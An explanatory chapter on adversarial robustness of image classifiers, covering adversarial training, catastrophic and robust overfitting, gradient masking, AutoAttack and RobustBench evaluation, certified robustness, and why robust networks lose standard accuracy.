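In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran experiments that set the pattern for later work. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, their adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unchanged digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. Ordinary training had reached 99.2% on unchanged digits, so adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

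The first layer of the MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each acted as a threshold, like those Tramèr and Boneh found. Mądry and colleagues tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. The learned robustness was also specific to the training radius, and accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded 0.3.

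CIFAR-10 was much harder. Mądry and colleagues trained a standard network and a version with layers ten times as wide, using three methods at a radius of 8/255:

| Network | Training | Unchanged images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
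| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The wide PGD-trained network's 45.8% accuracy under attack is now well below the best. A 2023 comparison includes a network with 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius.

Width helped robust training, but on CIFAR-10 it mostly improved accuracy on unchanged images. With PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the narrow one on unchanged images and only 2.1 points more accurate under attack. Switching from ordinary to PGD training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 13.3 points for the narrow network and 7.9 points for the wide one.

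The effect of network size, or capacity, was starker on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. Small networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. As the networks grew, training reached a lower worst-case loss.

An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training points, which a straight line can sometimes do. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box of permitted changes around each point on the correct side of its boundary. A straight line that separates the points may cut through many of these boxes, so the boundary has to bend around them, and a small network may be unable to represent it. A large box radius also makes it harder for training to leave a poor starting region, and increasing the radius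 gradually at the beginning can help.

### Collapse in one-step training

FGSM training needs a quarter of the gradient calculations of 7-step PGD training, but it did not protect the networks in the table against a stronger attack. Both FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than unchanged ones, yet 20-step PGD reduced their accuracy to zero.

A network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust. Suppose that along FGSM's single step the loss is 0.1 at the start, 3 halfway and 0.05 at the end. FGSM returns the end point, so the update barely changes the network, and the high-loss image halfway is never used in training. Mądry and colleagues describe this as overfitting to a very restricted set of adversarial examples. At small radii the problem was milder, because the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

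The failure can come after the classifier has become more robust. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10. The saved version that did best on held-out images had 42.6% accuracy under 10-step PGD. By the end of training, accuracy under PGD had fallen to 1.5%, while accuracy under FGSM was 94.2%.

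Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops towards zero, but the training curve does not show the failure because the loss on FGSM examples stays low. Another warning sign is higher accuracy under FGSM than on unchanged images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, so the attack must have stopped working. The network from the end of that run classified only 75.4% of unchanged images correctly, nearly 19 points below its accuracy under FGSM.

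The simplest protection is to test the network with a short PGD attack on held-out images after each epoch and, if it collapses, return to a checkpoint saved before the collapse. In the experiment by Robey and colleagues, the best FGSM checkpoint was only 4.1 points behind the best checkpoint from 10-step PGD training. FGSM needed two gradient calculations per update, while PGD needed 11. Stopping early gives up any improvement that further training might have brought.

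Other methods try to prevent the collapse. One is Fast AT, a one-step method that Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020. Robey and colleagues describe it as starting from a randomly changed image instead of the original. The random start makes it harder for the network to adapt to one predictable step.

Later work varies the number of attack steps during training. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, each step of an ℓ∞ attack pushes a colour value in the same direction until the change reaches the limit. If the gradient keeps changing sign along the path, many changes stay below the limit, and experiments have found that this is strongly associated with collapse. A training program can therefore measure the size of the changes and use more steps when they start to fall short of the limit.

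### Robust overfitting

Training with multi-step PGD avoids the sudden collapse but often leads to a slower decline in robust accuracy. Robey and colleagues trained a network with 10-step PGD and, as is normal, lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) partway through, at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on test images jumped, then fell for the rest of training. Under a 10-step PGD attack, it was 46.7% at the best checkpoint and 39.9% at the end, while standard accuracy hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.2%. Robey and colleagues credit Rice and colleagues (2020) with describing this pattern, known as robust overfitting.

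In the training curves, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on the test images falls. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the attack still works, but the robustness the network gains on its training images no longer carries over to new ones. The drop in robust test accuracy is barely visible in the curve of standard accuracy.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace the decline to a minority of difficult training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. After the learning rate fell, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to drop. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest stayed the same. The effect grew with the radius.

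One argument is that an attack makes hard images disproportionately harder. Consider a linear classifier that turns an image's distance from the decision boundary into a confidence. An easy image at a distance of 5 gets 99.3% confidence, and an attack that moves it 0.5 closer reduces this to 98.9%. For a hard image at a distance of 1, the same attack cuts the confidence from 73% to 62%. The hard image then has a much larger influence on the training update than the easy one.

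Lee and colleagues trained the network with and without the 5,000 hardest images to test whether it learned anything general from them. Its robust accuracy on those images fell from as high as 100% to about 0% when they were left out of training, even though it still did well on easy images it had never seen. It had apparently memorised the hard ones. Giving the hard images random labels made little difference to robust accuracy on the test set.

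Removing images from training had these effects:

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while standard accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Robust accuracy improved as Lee and colleagues removed up to about 20% of the images and declined when they removed more, though the turning point varied with the radius. They also prove that hard images reduce robustness in a simplified model where these images contain no robust features and have a feature that is reliable only during training. These assumptions already imply much of the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

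One proposal is to keep all the images and soften their labels, because the right number to remove is hard to find. Label smoothing sets the network's target confidence in the correct class, such as "cat", below 100% and spreads the rest over all the classes. The proposed method lowers the target further for harder images, which reduces the pressure to memorise them. Other researchers average the network's parameters over the course of training or use its earlier predictions as softer labels. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which measures robust accuracy on held-out images and keeps the best checkpoint.

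### Separate losses for the attacker and the learner

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the min-max formula itself. Users care about the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but training, like PGD, has to use a surrogate such as cross-entropy. This works for the learner because cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits the error. The attacker, however, wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that.

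A numerical version of their example shows what can go wrong. A classifier has ten classes, and only two changes to an image are available:

| Change | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the confidence | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | right |
| Favours one wrong class | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the change that spreads the confidence and misses the adversarial example. The learner then trains on an image that the network already classifies correctly. This objection applies only to problems with three or more classes, because with two classes the confidence in the correct class alone decides the prediction.

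The guarantee still holds for images whose worst-case loss is below 0.69. Above that level, maximising cross-entropy may miss an error.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class $j$, it maximises

$$f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta),$$

where $f_j$ and $f_y$ are the network's outputs for the wrong class and the correct one. It then keeps the change that gives the largest difference over all the wrong classes. If the true maximum is positive, that change is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image. In game theory, a game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here the players have different objectives, so the game is non-zero-sum.

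The attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". Its guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which gradient steps cannot ensure on a deep network.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that the PGD attack converges when it maximises a lower bound on the classification error, which they obtain by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. They also bound the number of training steps needed. Both results are for two-layer networks, and the bound on training steps also requires linearly separable data.

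Robey and colleagues compared BETA with PGD for training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies below are the lowest under any of five test attacks:

| Attack used in training | Standard, best checkpoint | Standard, final | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
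| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA almost eliminated the decline. With early stopping, though, the 10-step version was only 0.7 points more robust than PGD, and it needed far more computation. Each update takes 91 calculations (10 steps for each of nine wrong classes, plus one calculation for the parameters), compared with 11 for PGD. The 20-step version needs 181. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the theoretical argument and describes BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

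When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 classifiers while using fewer steps. This supports the choice of objective, but an existing targeted attack with the same number of steps was equal or slightly stronger on all nine. Changing the loss does not always help. Mądry and colleagues had earlier attacked their wide CIFAR-10 network with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which also compares the outputs for different classes. The network's accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with that loss, slightly higher than the 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

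The theoretical objection is sound, but the evidence that a shared loss causes robust overfitting is weaker. The learning curves come from one type of network on one dataset, and BETA differs from PGD in the compute it uses as well as in its objective. Lee and colleagues also improved robust accuracy by removing hard images while leaving the attacker's loss unchanged, so the shared loss is unlikely to be the only cause.

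## Measuring whether a classifier is robust

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may cause the classifier to mislabel images that it still classified correctly under a weaker attack.

As a small example, *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' guide to a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses 50 test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

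| Attack | Images still right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 92% |
| PGD | 29 | 58% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 27 | 54% |
| The same, then APGD with a second loss | 26 | 52% |

Fifty images are too few to estimate the network's robust accuracy reliably. The same network has 59.53% robust accuracy on the full test set, even under a stronger set of attacks. But every row in the table uses the same 50 images, so the fall in accuracy between rows comes from the attacks alone.

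Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and used it to test over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10 points.

### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and the MNIST network with thresholds and the overconfident text classifier both do it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

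*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can make gradients hard for an attacker to use. It may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may randomise the network or the input, so that the gradient changes each time it is computed. Or it may feed a network's output back in as input many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

The scale of a network's outputs can alone cause masking. Suppose a two-class network outputs 1 for an image's correct label and 0 for the other. Its confidence is 73%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the difference between the gradients of the two outputs, multiplied by 0.27 (one minus the confidence). Multiplying all the network's outputs by 1,000 doesn't change any image's label, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the confidence is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it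 to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it could work with a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient gives it no direction.

Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the same attack work much better.

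Several results that should be impossible for a good attack give masking away:

- **A one-step attack fools more images than an iterative one.** PGD can correct its direction after each step, so it should do at least as well as FGSM. If it does worse, the gradients along the way are misleading.
- **A transferred or black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows everything the other attacker knows and more. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of masking, and treats high accuracy under white-box attacks with only fair accuracy under black-box ones as a sign of masking mixed with some real robustness.
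- **Accuracy stays above zero at a huge radius.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 1 can replace any picture with any other. Accuracy above zero means that the attack has failed.

A network with a Neural ODE block, a component that solves a differential equation, shows the second sign. According to RobustBench, its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on the ordinary network it was built from. That ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the results no longer showed any gain from the block.

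A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Researchers had started to treat five common signs of masking as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network and found that the five signs do not cover every case.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

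AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if none of them makes the classifier mislabel it. The tester has nothing to tune, which removes one common source of weak evaluations.

| Part | How it searches | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps, any wrong label | A strong general attack |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of 9 wrong labels | Rescaling the outputs cannot hide its gradient |
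| Targeted FAB | 100 steps towards each of 9 wrong labels | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, instead of the highest loss |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries with random changes | Uses no gradients |

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which may be too large to settle on a peak or too small to explore. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs. At a radius of 8/255, it begins with steps of 16/255. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

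The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with the scaling problem. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the output for the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest outputs. For outputs of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying the outputs by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. It becomes positive only when the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong label at a time.

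The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's tests. Across 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. Under PGD with momentum and a good fixed step size, it was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR.

Square Attack is the safeguard against gradient masking. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that masking does not affect it, because it tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. But a random search with a limited number of queries can miss adversarial examples that an attack with good gradients would find. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

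### When a defence needs its own attack

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. Testing an ordinary network with adversarial training rarely requires one. RobustBench lists several such networks whose designers used AutoAttack and a further targeted attack, and the extra attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

The picture changes when a defence adds an unusual component. MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes a network that has already had adversarial training and inserts operators that remove small variations in its internal features. Where an operator flattens a feature, the gradient is zero. Testers responded with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real network forwards but replaces the awkward step with a smooth one when it computes the gradient. The results below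 come from RobustBench's pages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to make all three networks more robust under AutoAttack, but under the adaptive attack all three were less robust than the networks they started from. RobustBench flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, but it flagged none of these.

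A tester should therefore design an attack for any defence that has steps with zero or missing gradients, uses randomness, runs an optimisation each time it classifies an image, or shows any sign of masking. One defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 30 restarts of Square Attack combined with one of APGD cut this to 7.40%. In a separate adaptive evaluation on a different network, the same defence had 0.16% accuracy.

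Adaptive attacks are slow to design, and their quality depends on the tester. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that their designers had already tried to test with adaptive attacks.

### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench tries to make adaptive attacks mostly unnecessary by restricting which defences it accepts. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, though they make an exception for those with a proven guarantee. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and they rank each defence by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

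Four of the seven tracks use norm limits, and the other three use natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, with no adversary. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust networks on the norm-limited tracks, including 98 on the main CIFAR-10 track. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) lead the main CIFAR-10 track with a network trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. Wang and colleagues (2023) lead two other tracks, and Xu and colleagues lead on ImageNet. Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021) lead the corruption tracks for both CIFAR datasets with combinations of compressed networks, and Tian and colleagues (2022) lead the corruption track for ImageNet.

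| Track | Leader | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Wang | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wang | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Xu | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | Diffenderfer | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | Diffenderfer | 79.93% | 71.08% |
| ImageNet, corruptions | Tian | 81.38% | 67.55% |

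The two CIFAR rows for 8/255 show the ranking from early April 2026. The other rows come from RobustBench's May 2026 list of downloadable models, which omits a few entries. The newest networks on the main CIFAR-10 track date from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind research.

Networks on that track have improved greatly. One from the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues now scores 44.04%, nearly 30 points below the leader. Comparisons can still go wrong if they use the wrong column. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network because he uses its AutoAttack figure of 75.28%, which the adaptive attack's result has since replaced.

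### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an image alters the label the network gives it. One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate limits on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. If the correct label's output stays highest throughout, no attack within the set can succeed. The limits may be too loose to prove this, and the image then counts as uncertified even if the network is robust on it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The main CIFAR-10 track includes one network that RobustBench describes as verifiably robust, a small one published in 2020. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The tradeoff is low accuracy on unchanged images, only 44.73%. The leading network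 has more than twice the accuracy under attack, but without a proof. Because the certified network dates from 2020, it is a poor guide to what certification can achieve today.

### Other norms, larger radii and natural corruptions

A classifier that is truly robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller radius in the same norm, but it may not be robust at larger ones. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under attack dropped sharply beyond its training radius.

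Robustness under one norm gives only a weak guarantee under another. An ℓ2 change of length 8/255 cannot move any colour value by more than 8/255, so ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes up to about 0.03. The usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5, about 16 times as large. Conversely, ℓ2 robustness at 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers ℓ∞ changes up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255.

Networks often do better than these guarantees, but not reliably. Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against one norm each and tested them against all three, at radii of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1):

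| Norm used in training | Unchanged | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞ network did well against ℓ2 changes but badly against ℓ1 changes. The ℓ1 network was not robust even to ℓ1 changes. It resisted the PGD attack fairly well, but attacks that use only the predicted label broke it, which again suggests masked gradients.

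The design of a network affects how well its robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches with a short stack of convolutions, and also changed the training method. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks improved, and robustness to the unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks improved even more.

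Classifiers can also be tested on natural corruptions, where adversarial training has mixed results. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three with ℓ∞ adversarial training got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over all types of corruption, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network scores 73.46% and a strong ℓ∞-trained network scores 82.82%, though that network is larger and had extra training data. On ImageNet, the one ℓ∞-trained network in RobustBench's corruption list scores 36.09%, while a smaller ordinary network scores 39.48%.

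### Checklist for a claimed robust accuracy

1. Note the dataset, norm and radius. The leading ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures use different ℓ∞ radii, so their difference does not show which network is more robust.
2. Find the attack. FGSM or a short PGD run gives only a loose upper bound, and AutoAttack is the minimum for a serious claim.
3. Look for unusual components, randomness or optimisation inside the defence. If there are any, wait for an adaptive attack by someone other than the designer.
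4. See whether the tester tried transferred attacks and a very large radius. Accuracy should fall to zero as the radius grows.
5. Check the number of test images. Sampling error alone is about 3 points either way for 1,000 images and 1 point for 10,000.
6. Compare the defence with the network it started from, under equally strong attacks. Otherwise a good base network can make a useless addition look effective.
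7. Read the standard accuracy and the training data alongside the robust figure, since extra images may account for a gain that the designers credit to their method.
8. For a certified figure, check that the proof covers the stated norm and radius, and do not rank it against accuracy under attack as if the two were the same measure.

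## Why robust classifiers lose standard accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unchanged images, as it did with the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some argue that for certain data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Others argue that such a classifier exists for ordinary photographs, but that training fails to produce it because of too few examples, too little network capacity or the wrong training method.

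In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unchanged images when the training set was small, mainly on MNIST. Such a gain might be expected, since attacked images give the network more varied examples with correct labels. As the researchers added training images, the gain shrank, and the robust networks eventually became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

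### Data on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which robust classifiers unavoidably lose standard accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, independently of the others. As an example, we can set $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

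The sign of a single Gaussian feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 features has the same mean, $0.1y$, but a standard deviation of only 1/30. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.2. It subtracts $0.2y$ from each Gaussian feature, which moves their average from around $0.1y$ to around $-0.1y$. It can shrink the first feature only from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so that feature's sign never changes.

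| Classifier | Unchanged inputs | Under attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination of all 901 features | 99.95% | 0.58% |
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% |

The general bound covers every classifier. If standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the radius is at least $2\eta$, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves.

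The factor of 19 arises because a classifier cannot distinguish two kinds of input. An attacked input with label $+1$ and a right first feature has a first feature of $+1$, but its other 900 features look like those of label $-1$. An unchanged input with label $-1$ and a wrong first feature has exactly the same distribution. A classifier must therefore get the same share of these unchanged inputs wrong as it gets of the attacked inputs right. Inputs with a right first feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so each point of standard accuracy lost on the unchanged inputs can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

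The proof holds for a network of any size, even with unlimited training data, because it uses the true data distribution. But it assumes that every robust feature is sometimes wrong and that the radius is large enough to reverse the weak features. If the first feature always matched the label, it alone would give 100% in both columns. If the radius were 0.01, the average would still be right 99.65% of the time under attack. The theorem therefore proves that a loss of standard accuracy can be unavoidable, but it does not establish whether photographs meet its premises.

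Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data, using linear classifiers. An ℓ∞ attack can reduce a linear classifier's margin by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so putting weight on a feature helps only if the average of $yx_i$ is roughly $\varepsilon$ or more. In the constructed problem, that average is 0.9 for the first feature and 0.1 for the other 900, and a robust linear classifier gives no weight to those 900. On MNIST, a linear classifier adversarially trained to tell 5s from 7s also gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only a few of the most correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training. These results support the account for linear classifiers on digits, but deep networks on photographs are very different.

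### Useful features that an attack can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested deep networks on photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ from an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In a two-class problem, it is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and it is robust if it also stays useful after the worst permitted change, so that

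$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta\in S} y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unchanged inputs, but the adversary can change it so that it predicts the wrong label on average. In the constructed problem, an adversary with a radius of 0.2 can lower the first feature's value from 0.9 to 0.7, but this feature is robust because its value remains positive. The same adversary can lower each Gaussian feature's value from about 0.1 to about −0.1, so these features are non-robust.

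To find out whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the classifier labels the image "cat".
4. Save the picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
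5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the saved pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unchanged images with their correct labels.

One version used random target classes, and another used a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog is assigned the target class "cat". Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

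| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the more demanding test, because a classifier that learned what a dog looks like would call every dog in the test set a cat. The classifier trained under this rule reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned something in the tiny changes that also appears in unchanged photographs of the target class.

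In the random version, the changes may also have slightly strengthened robust features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. They also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so non-robust features are not the only source of adversarial examples.

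A second experiment removed non-robust features from the training images. For each image $x$, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained encoder gave it nearly the same representation as $x$. They gave the new image the label of $x$. Ordinary training on these new images produced a classifier with good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they built the images with an ordinary encoder instead, the classifier had almost no robustness.

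These experiments show that ordinary classifiers can gain accuracy from non-robust features, and adversarial training discourages classifiers from using them. This lowers standard accuracy only if the robust features can't supply the same information, which the experiments do not test. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset where ordinary training produces an accurate but non-robust classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

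### Superposition and the capacity of the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in superposition, which occurs when a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's output, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Activating one feature then slightly activates the ones it overlaps with.

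Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. Activating one of them by 0.2 adds 0.02 to "cat", and the network can learn a threshold that ignores such a small signal. An adversary who activates all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, which may pass the threshold. Small effects add up the same way in the weighted sum behind the panda attack.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, leaving fewer features per unit. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much as in the robust one.

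The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition, but it does not show that superposition made the ordinary networks vulnerable.

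Gorton and Lewis suggest, without testing it, that robust classifiers lose standard accuracy because they give up some of the extra capacity that superposition provides. If robustness requires less superposition, a network of the same size can represent fewer features, and some of the missing ones may have helped it classify unchanged images. This would explain why PGD training reduced standard accuracy less in the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues than in the narrow one. But the wide network could also better fit the more complicated boundary that robustness can require.

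The result of the relabelling experiment is consistent with both non-robust features and superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the small changes activate combinations of useful features through interference, so a new classifier could learn from these changes under either explanation.

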